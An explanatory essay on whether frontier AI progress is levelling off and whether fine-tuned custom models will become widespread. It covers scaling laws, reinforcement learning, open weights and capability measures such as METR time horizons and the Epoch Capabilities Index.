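# Is AI capability growth levelling off, and will anyone be able to make a custom model?

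## How AI models are made, and the two forecasts

A large language model is a program that produces text, code or other output by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a sequence. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The best models have improved quickly since about 2020, and people who study or sell them often make two forecasts about what happens next. The plateau forecast is that improvement will soon slow sharply, so that for some years the best models will be about as good as they are now. The custom-model forecast is that training will become so cheap and easy that very many people and organisations will train models for their own purposes, such as answering a bank's customers.

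### Who has made the forecasts

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes for *The New Yorker*, made the case for a plateau in August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a lukewarm reception. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, he asked whether the AI of the day was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". He argued that the big jumps to the earlier models GPT-3 and GPT-4 had come from making models larger and training them on more text. After GPT-4, further increases brought smaller and smaller gains, and the companies turned to refining models they already had. He expected this to yield somewhat better products but no more great leaps.

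That view was reasonable in the summer of 2025. Kirgis (2026) agreed in a personal essay the following March, *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, but judged that newer results on the length of task that models can complete had refuted the strongest version of the claim. In programming, according to the software developer Willison (2026), the change came in November 2025, when small improvements enabled models to solve a whole set of harder coding problems.

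Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has doubted the industry's course for longer. His 2022 article "Deep learning is hitting a wall" attacked the idea that size alone would bring understanding. Three years later Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argued that adding data and chips had failed to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across the whole range of mental work. He allowed that scaling might be part of the solution. By November 2026 his complaint had moved towards money and reliability. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, conceded there was a case that the models were improving, but replied that they might not improve fast enough to justify the trillions going into them. One could accept all of this and still expect next year's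 best model to be far better than this year's, because other methods can take over when one runs out, and a product can keep improving while it loses money. Neither problem is itself a plateau in what the models can do, though either might lead to one.

The other forecast comes from Clément Delangue, co-founder and chief executive of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. He told an audience in New York in November 2025 to expect "a multiplicity of models that are more customized, specialized", according to AI News' *Hugging Face CEO says we're in an LLM bubble* (2025). His example was a bank's customer chatbot, which doesn't need to discuss the meaning of life. A smaller model would do, and the bank could perhaps run it more cheaply and quickly on its own machines. *Hugging Face CEO warns the massive LLM bubble could burst next year* (Gülen, 2025) reported that at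 the same event he warned of a bubble in large language models that might burst within a year. That warning concerned company valuations, not what models can do. In 2026, Turing Post reported that he expects the number of people who train, fine-tune and run models themselves to grow from a few million to tens of millions, perhaps 100 million. In Observer's *Why Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue Turned Down Half a Billion Dollars*, he said his company's old prediction that open models would matter most was "maybe a little bit too ambitious and too early".

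Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, has built a business on the same expectation. It sells Tinker, a service through which customers train models on rented machines. The company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) attributes the small size of the market so far to a lack of good tools rather than a lack of value to customers, an explanation in which the company has an obvious interest. Before such services, a firm that wanted a custom model had to hire an infrastructure team, find its own chips and recover failed training runs itself.

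Yichuan Zhang, who runs the AI company Boltzbit, thinks the industry has made AI models very easy to use but nearly impossible to make. In *The democratization of AI stopped at the wrong layer*, Zhang points to the billions of dollars, scarce specialists and vast datasets that a leading model requires, and to the need to repeat the training every six to twelve months. Much of the apparent conflict between Zhang and Thinking Machines Lab arises because they have different parts of the process in mind.

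### From random numbers to a working model

A language model is built around a very long list of numbers called parameters, or weights. The models available through Tinker have between 4 billion and 1 trillion parameters. A fixed series of calculations combines the parameters with the text so far to give a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculations. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them.

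Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The model predicts each token in an enormous collection of text from the tokens before it. A standard measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 has an error of about 0.7 on that token, and one that gave it 0.05 has an error of about 3. The training program uses calculus to find which way to nudge each parameter to reduce the error, then nudges them all at once. It repeats this step over trillions of tokens. The model picks up a good deal of grammar and geography without being explicitly taught either, because it can't predict text well without them.

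The resulting model is knowledgeable but awkward to use. When given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Everything done to turn it into a useful assistant is called post-training, and there are two main ways to do it.

One is training on examples. People or other models write requests and good responses to them, and the developer runs the same prediction step on this much smaller collection. The model learns to give responses like those in the examples.

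The other is reinforcement learning, which needs no example answers to copy. The model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the task is to write code, the score can be whether the code passes its tests. Mathematics also suits the method because a computer can check many answers. Legal strategies and eulogies are much harder to score automatically, and a good part of the dispute over the plateau forecast is about how much that matters. By early 2025, Marcus was arguing that gains in mathematics and coding owed a lot to the ease of producing verified data in those fields, and would not carry over well to open-ended problems in the real world.

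Newport compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. The comparison is helpful, but it makes post-training sound minor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that improvement is increasingly concentrated in post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts wrote the review at the request of governments, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) present it as a synthesis of current evidence.

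Post-training is also the part that outsiders can do. Training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples or tasks is called fine-tuning, and a custom model here means one whose parameters someone has trained for a single user's or organisation's purpose. Tinker reduces the job to four commands, which have the model generate text, work out which way each parameter should move, move the parameters, and save the result. The customer supplies the data and decides what counts as a good answer, while Thinking Machines Lab manages the machines. The company means this kind of fine-tuning when it speaks of people making their own models, whereas Zhang means the whole process, including pretraining, so both can be right.

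### After training: time to think, and software around the model

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. A trained model uses some for every token it produces. Developers found that a model often does better if it writes out private working before it answers. Users see this as a pause for "thinking". More working uses more compute for each answer, so performance can rise without any change to the model's parameters.

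Thinking before answering can raise or lower a model's accuracy. Lasn (2026), in *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, ran three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a laptop with thinking switched on and off. The smallest got five of eight database queries right without thinking and all eight with it. The largest, asked to write ten short JavaScript functions, got all ten right in 51 seconds without thinking, but only five right in 14 minutes with it.

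The harness is the ordinary software that surrounds a model, runs the tools it calls for and decides what information reaches it. A model and a harness together make an agent, which can carry out a task over many steps. Harnesses have grown large. The one behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had more than 500,000 lines of code when the company accidentally published it in March 2026, according to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026). Marcus regards such software as the real source of recent progress. He says that since late 2023 companies have been wrapping their models in conventional programming while letting the public believe that they only make the models bigger. If he is right, that would count against the theory that size is everything, but it would do little to support a plateau, since a user who gets better work out of an agent gains just as much whichever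 part improved. The harness also matters to the custom-model forecast, because a firm can customise somebody else's model by writing its own instructions and connecting its own files and tools. The result can fit the firm well, but it is not a custom model, since the firm has not trained any parameters.

### Open and closed weights

Whether an outsider can fine-tune a model depends first on who holds the parameters. The parameters of a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, stay on its developer's computers. Customers send and receive text through an API, a connection between programs, and the developer decides what else they may do. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi among the open-weight models, and keeps the term "open source" for developers who also release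 the training data and code, as the Allen Institute for AI does with its OLMo models. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, because Nvidia publishes much but not all of the data behind them.

Open weights let someone who wants a custom model start from one whose pretraining another organisation has already paid for. This saves them a great deal of money, which explains the traffic at Hugging Face. The site had more than 18 million users and 3 million models when Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.9 billion, a deal announced in September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Zhang replies that the owner of a downloaded model cannot repeat the process that produced it, that the model becomes outdated as the world changes, and that tuning it well still takes skill, compute and clean data. Anyone who relies on open weights also relies on companies continuing to release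 them.

### The inputs to progress

Making models better takes compute, data, algorithms and researchers. Compute depends on chips, electricity and the money to buy them. Data includes the text for pretraining and, increasingly, the examples and scored tasks for post-training. Algorithms are the methods used to make the models. When they improve, a developer needs less training compute to reach a given level of performance, which researchers call a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments that need a good deal of compute, so the inputs are not independent.

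People in the field disagree about which of these accounts for the improvement in models. In 2020 a group at OpenAI published scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its compute, data and number of parameters. The error fell smoothly as all three grew. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, had guessed something similar in 2017. Infobae reports that he summed up the idea in 2026 by saying that ingenuity and new methods do not matter much next to compute, data and length of training. Marcus objects that such formulas describe past observations and could stop holding at any time, and that error in predicting words is a poor measure of understanding. The first half of the objection is correct, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has conceded it in public. But it means only that the trend could break. Forecasting a plateau requires a reason to think the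 trend will break, and a reason to think that the other inputs will not make up the difference.

### The best model and a good enough one

The plateau forecast is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, while the custom-model forecast is about the cost of making a model that is good enough for a particular job. Lin Qiao, who runs Fireworks AI, a competitor of Hugging Face, told Observer in *Why Clément Delangue Sold Hugging Face to Nvidia After Turning It Down* (2026) that nobody needs to drive a Ferrari to go grocery shopping. Similarly, a custom model can be good enough for its job even if frontier models keep improving.

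*When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) retells a story about aviation from a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski. By the mid-1960s, aircraft had been getting faster and larger for so many years that some people thought commercial space travel was close. Boeing treated the 747 as secondary to its planned supersonic airliner, which never flew. Airliners today are no faster than the 747 was, but flying has become far cheaper and more common. Flying could also have become more accessible while top speeds kept rising, and AI may develop that way, with the best model continuing to improve while the price of an adequate one keeps falling.

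People discuss the two forecasts together because the value of a custom model depends on what one could rent instead. Suppose a bank spends six months and a large sum on a model that handles its disputed payments better than any general model does. If general models stall, the bank may keep that advantage for years and earn back the money. If they advance quickly, a general model released a few months later may do the job better, and the bank would lose its advantage unless it could cheaply repeat the training on a newer base model. Someone who expects a plateau therefore has more reason to expect custom models to spread than someone who expects rapid progress.

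Frontier models are still advancing fast in December 2026, most visibly in mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and independent mathematicians confirmed it by computer the next day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubted that the method would carry over to fields without automatic checking. A Stanford study of the same month described scaling as running into limits, according to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*. Open-weight models are close behind the closed frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best of them, Kimi K3.1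 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December. Anyone with data and some programming skill can pay to fine-tune a model, but only a few companies can afford to build a frontier model from scratch.

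## What would count as a plateau

The claim that AI is levelling off can mean that extra spending on chips buys less improvement than it used to, that models are improving more slowly each year, that there is a level they will never pass, or that scores on some well-known test have stopped rising. Newport, for example, started from the shrinking gains of larger models and ended with a forecast about the coming years. These claims need separate evidence, because all of them except the yearly slowdown can be true while models improve as fast as ever.

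### Diminishing returns and the calendar

A plateau is a lasting fall towards zero in the rate of capability growth over time, on a stated measure. An input has diminishing returns when each further unit of it brings a smaller gain than the one before. Whether diminishing returns lead to a plateau depends on how fast the input grows.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, supply numbers for an example. They rate models on a capability scale where GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. On that scale capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

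C = k ln F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate for k is about 0.17, an average over three families of Meta's Llama models. Doubling the compute then adds 0.17 × ln 2, or about 0.12, to capability, whatever the starting point. This means that returns to compute diminish steeply. A developer that goes from one unit of compute to two gains 0.12, but the next 0.12 takes two more units, the one after that takes four more, and the one after that takes eight more.

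Now suppose the developer's compute grows fourfold every year. It gains 0.17 × ln 4, or about 0.23, in the first year and the same again in the tenth. Capability climbs in a straight line over time, even though each unit of compute is worth less and less. Better algorithms come on top of that, and Ho and colleagues estimate that they add about 0.30 a year. The total of 0.53 is close to the 0.55 a year they measured among frontier models. (It ought to be close, since they worked out the share of algorithms from what compute left unexplained.)

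The same figures imply that if compute stopped growing, capability growth would fall by nearly half, which is a serious slowdown but not a plateau. The split is very uncertain, because estimates of k run from 0.12 to 0.20 and the yearly gain at fixed compute could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. Researchers also need compute to find better algorithms, so a freeze would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

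A ceiling is a level that models couldn't pass no matter how much the inputs grew. The formula above has no ceiling, because ln F rises without limit, but capability would still stop rising if F and b both stopped growing. Progress can therefore stop without a ceiling, for instance because the money has run out. It can also be fast a year before models reach a ceiling, so a single year's progress, whether flat or fast, doesn't establish whether one exists.

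### Tests that run out of questions

Tests marked by percentage correct have a ceiling, at 100% or a little below. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how models approached that ceiling on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. The scores flattened because MMLU had become saturated, meaning that the best models had so little left to get wrong that the test could no longer distinguish between them. Scores were still rising on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that MMLU's lead author helped to write, where the best score went from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

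This happens even when progress is steady, because test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. The curve is usually modelled with the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Suppose a model's ability matches the difficulty of a test, so that it scores 50%. If each successor has one more unit of ability than the last, the scores run 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 1, though every model improved by the same amount. At the bottom of the curve, models can improve a great deal while scoring close to zero, and then seem to take off.

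Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test made of visual puzzles, rose from near zero to near the maximum in 18 months. The test belongs to a series that François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed around puzzles that are new to whoever attempts them. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 (Chollet and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*), and its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Entrants to the yearly ARC Prize contest, whose winning programs run offline, have nearly caught up. Their best score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). OpenAI's next model can add at most 4.2 points to the company's record on ARC-AGI-2, however good the model is.

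ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into a small game without telling it the rules or the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% with the standard harness (the software around the model). Scores depend heavily on the harness, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness in September and 99.9% with the adapter.

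Two months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%. The gain between the two models on the same test was 7.6 points with one harness and 0.1 with the adapter. Anyone who saw only the adapter scores could have wrongly concluded that progress had stopped. The 100% also doesn't mean that there is nothing left to learn. ARC Prize's organisers have pointed out that their closed puzzles leave out much of the real world's complexity, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

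### Measuring models in human hours

A scale with no upper limit would avoid the problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time skilled people need to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR begins with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. The easiest are fragments of a programmer's work that take between 1 and 30 seconds, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The hardest take about 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours average to two. METR's *Task-Completion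 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes what happens next. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. METR then fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ is the logistic function again. Fitting finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

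With natural logarithms and β = 1, an agent with a horizon h of four hours has odds of success of h/t on a task of length t. On a one-hour task the odds are 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of success, so its 80% time horizon is one hour. An agent with the same h and a steeper slope is more reliable on tasks shorter than h and less reliable on longer ones.

| Human time for the task | Chance of success, β = 1 | Chance of success, β = 2 |
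|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 94% |
| 2 hours | 67% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 6% |

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

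The human times are a weak point. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR drew them from a very small and biased sample of people. METR itself thinks they are probably too long, because its contractors lack the background that someone doing the job would have. If every human time were double what it should be, correcting the error would halve every model's horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged, so it would not affect whether there is a plateau. An error that grew with the length of the task would change the shape of the trend, however, and METR has few measured times for long tasks. When it enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. The new mix of tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

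A shortage of hard tasks also affects this measure, by making its estimates imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. Estimating h requires tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it completes, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest ones METR had, which left little evidence of where its ability ended. METR's earlier estimate was 14.5 hours, and Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved it to 8 or 20. METR later lowered the estimate to 12 after correcting an error in its fitting, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The interval from 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the recent pace, so a model could be well ahead of the trend or well behind it and still fall inside that range.

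METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on this collection of tasks are unreliable. Adding long tasks narrows the uncertainty, and enlarging the collection cut the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But long tasks are expensive to make. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, if a good programmer would agree to spend a month on it. By November 2026 METR had some harder tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates of up to 27 hours for public models on those tasks.

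### Joining many tests into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids human timings. It gets around saturation by using models that took several tests to work out how hard the tests are relative to one another. Ho and colleagues developed the method on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assume that every score follows the same kind of curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A program adjusts these numbers together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible.

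Suppose two tests both have α = 1. On the easy one, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, which puts B two units above A. On the hard one, B scores 27% and model C scores 73%, which puts C two units above B. C must be four units above A, even though A and C have no test in common. Comparisons like this are noisier with real data, so Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

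The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum. As old tests saturate, harder ones replace them, provided that people keep writing new tests.

An index of this kind also helps show whether a slowdown is lasting, as the definition of a plateau requires. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, when Newport was writing, and two months later the best model scored 150.3. By 11 December the best score was 155.1, according to Epoch AI. Over the whole four months, the best score rose at its recent pace of about 14 points a year. Companies release models at irregular intervals and the scores are uncertain by a few points, so a couple of flat months are very weak evidence of a plateau.

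Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method would detect an acceleration in simulated data. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations where the pace had not changed. Anyone who announces a slowdown after a few disappointing months probably runs a similar risk.

### Straight line or exponential

When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the same rule of thumb for the 80% horizon, but argues that neither scale reflects messy workplace tasks. If the rule holds, a gain of ΔE points multiplies the horizon by 2^(ΔE/5). The table applies this to an imaginary model with a score of 150 and an 80% horizon of one hour, whose successors gain 14 points a year.

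| | ECI | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 150 | 1 hour |
| After 1 year | 164 | 7 hours |
| After 2 years | 178 | 49 hours |
| After 3 years | 192 | about 340 hours |

The two columns describe the same models, but the index rises in a straight line while the horizon grows exponentially. The same progress can therefore slow down on one scale and speed up on the other. Before developers trained models to reason at length, the frontier gained about 6 ECI points a year. A return to that pace would cut growth on the index by more than half, but the horizon would still double every ten months, adding more hours each year than the year before. If the horizon instead grew by a steady ten hours a year, from 10 to 20 to 30 to 40, the yearly gains on the index would be 5 points, then 2.9, then 2.1. They would keep shrinking towards zero, which is what a plateau looks like.

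Epoch AI suggests that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the index, but Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any existing scale has this property. METR's horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released ten weeks later. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis's explanation is that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. A mathematics student may do in minutes what takes a child weeks, but the student isn't thousands of times as able. On this view it makes sense to take the logarithm of the horizon, as Epoch AI did to compare rates of progress in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). On a log scale, the horizon looks much like the index.

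The spacing of the index also depends partly on the assumption that every test has the same S-shaped curve. Lewis concedes that other reasonable curves would barely change the broad picture. The more serious objection is that people write new tests to separate the models that are current at the time. By Lewis's estimate, benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones did, and they lean towards the mathematics and coding that reasoning models are good at. METR's longer tasks may have a similar effect. Part of the speed-up that both measures show from 2024 could therefore come from the tests. A future change in the tests could also produce an apparent slowdown or hide a real one.

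A complete stop is easier to recognise than a slowdown. If the best models stopped improving, the index, the horizon and any other scale that gives better models higher numbers would all go flat. The strongest plateau forecast, that next year's models will be about as good as this year's, can therefore be tested without agreeing on which scale to use. Weaker forecasts, that progress will only slow, mean little unless they specify a scale.

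The best scale depends on the question. The horizon in hours, preferably at 80% reliability or better, suits someone who wants to know when an agent could take over a week-long programming project. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short. The index or the logarithm of the horizon is more useful for comparing the pace of research in 2024 and 2026, because the latest model doesn't dwarf all earlier ones on either scale. For an investor, the relevant unit is money, which Lewis suspects may be the least bad unit of all.

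The bank with a customer chatbot needs a narrower measure, the share of its customers' questions that the chatbot handles properly. Small gains still matter near 100%, because going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures, though it would hardly show on a chart. Eventually this share would level off because the chatbot was already handling almost every question properly, even if frontier models were still improving.

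## Whether larger training runs still pay

The usual case for a plateau starts from the size of training runs:

1. Most of the progress up to GPT-4 came from larger pretraining runs.
2. Each further enlargement brings a smaller gain.
3. No other method can take over.
4. Progress will therefore slow sharply.

The history is broadly right. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and by Epoch AI's estimates OpenAI used roughly 70 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3. Returns also fall, but OpenAI knew that before it released GPT-3, so falling returns can't explain a slowdown by themselves. The claim that nothing else can take over is the weak step in the argument.

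### What the scaling laws implied

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published their scaling laws in January 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many small models and compared each one's error in predicting text with the compute that went into it. The best results at each level of compute followed a simple formula:

L ∝ C^−0.05

L is the average error per token, C is training compute, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, cutting it by about 11%. An error of 3.0 would fall to 2.67 with ten times the compute, 2.38 with a hundred times and 2.12 with a thousand times. Each tenfold increase reduces the error by less, first by 0.33, then by 0.29, then by 0.26. Halving the error takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

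Diminishing returns were therefore part of the scaling law from the start. A modest improvement from a run ten times larger is what the law predicts, and only a clearly smaller drop in error than the formula gives would be evidence against it. Outsiders could seldom check, because the leading companies stopped publishing how much compute they used and what error they reached.

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so extra compute can go towards a bigger model or more text. Kaplan's group recommended using most of it for a bigger model. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. They tested this by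 training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. It took about as much compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, and scored about 7 points higher on MMLU. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) attributed the Kaplan group's mistake to experiments on very small models and some technical choices, such as leaving certain parameters out of the count.

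Hoffmann's group also included a minimum error in the formula, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. They estimated it at 1.69 on their data. Only the error above that minimum shrinks, by about 30% for each tenfold increase in compute, so an error of 2.00 would fall to 1.91, then 1.84, then 1.80. The minimum limits how well a model can predict text, but not necessarily what it can do, since reinforcement learning doesn't reward prediction.

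### Orion and the reports of a wall

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the largest new models were falling short of expectations. *The Information* wrote that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees did not find it reliably better at coding. Days later Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini had missed internal expectations. Anthropic's delayed Claude 3.5 Opus was better than its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost seemed to warrant. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In an interview covered in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected an age of research to follow.

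OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of the company, said it had taken roughly ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. Ho and colleagues rate GPT-4.5 at 2.09 on their capability scale, 0.49 above GPT-4. By their formula, ten times the compute should add 0.17 × ln 10, or 0.39. The larger run seems to have raised capability by about as much as the trend implied, though one might have hoped that two years of better methods would add more.

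Customers compared GPT-4.5 with the models they already had, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had reached 1.97 four months earlier. OpenAI also charged 30 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and withdrew it from the API that July. The extra compute had improved the model, but not enough to justify the price.

### Other ways to spend compute

OpenAI already had a better use for its computers when the reports about Orion appeared. Two months earlier, in September 2024, it had previewed o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out long private reasoning before answering. On the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the first attempt, while GPT-4o solved 12%.

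Ho and colleagues rate o1 at 2.28 and GPT-4o, its probable starting point, at 1.77. The gain of 0.51 is slightly larger than GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4. Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, though these models use much more compute for every answer. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The speed-up in the Epoch Capabilities Index also roughly coincides with the arrival of these models, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

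When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, some people again claimed that AI progress had stalled. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* objected that reviewers were comparing GPT-5 with rival models a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. On one composite of leading benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69. More frequent releases make each step look smaller even when the yearly pace is the same.

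In the 2025 podcast interview *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel that the method had "finally worked" in language models, though he considered the proof conclusive only for competitive programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns. OpenAI's charts for o1 showed accuracy rising by roughly the same amount each time reinforcement learning, or thinking time, was multiplied by the same factor. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), concluded from those charts that a given gain in accuracy took about twice as many tenfold increases in training as in thinking time.

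Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute at first because it started so small. If it takes 1% of a model's training compute, using ten times as much raises the total by only 9%. If it already takes half, using ten times as much makes the total 5.5 times as large. Josh You of Epoch AI pointed out in May 2025 that OpenAI had used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning in o3 as in o1, a much faster increase than in its total compute. Josh You expected such increases to last a year or so at most, after which compute for reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as the total.

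The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it applies to one method, and overall progress had not slowed by late 2026. METR investigated Anthropic with unusual access and estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast (1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no strong diminishing returns, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Gains from reinforcement learning may still have slowed, with better pretraining and AI's help with research making up the difference.

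### How fast the compute requirement falls

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who used to lead Cohere's research laboratory, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that training compute has become an unreliable guide to performance. Small recent models often beat much larger ones from a few years before, which is a good reason not to judge a model by its compute alone. The case for giving up large runs is weaker, because many of the methods that improve a small model also improve a large one.

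Estimates of algorithmic efficiency quantify the trend that Hooker describes, but they differ widely. If efficiency improves 2.5 times a year, matching last year's performance takes 40% of the compute it took then.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, track the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error. It fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Some of that fall could come from better software making the same chips work faster, rather than from using less compute. But Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found that such effects were fairly minor, so it is reasonable to treat the 700-fold fall as a fall in compute.

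Ho and colleagues' estimate of about sixfold a year would come to 280,000-fold over the same seven years, 400 times the other figure. Much of the gap is because the two figures measure different things. Matching the error of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, depends on pretraining alone. Frontier models' benchmark results also reflect post-training, and developers increasingly choose training data to suit the tasks they want their models to do well.

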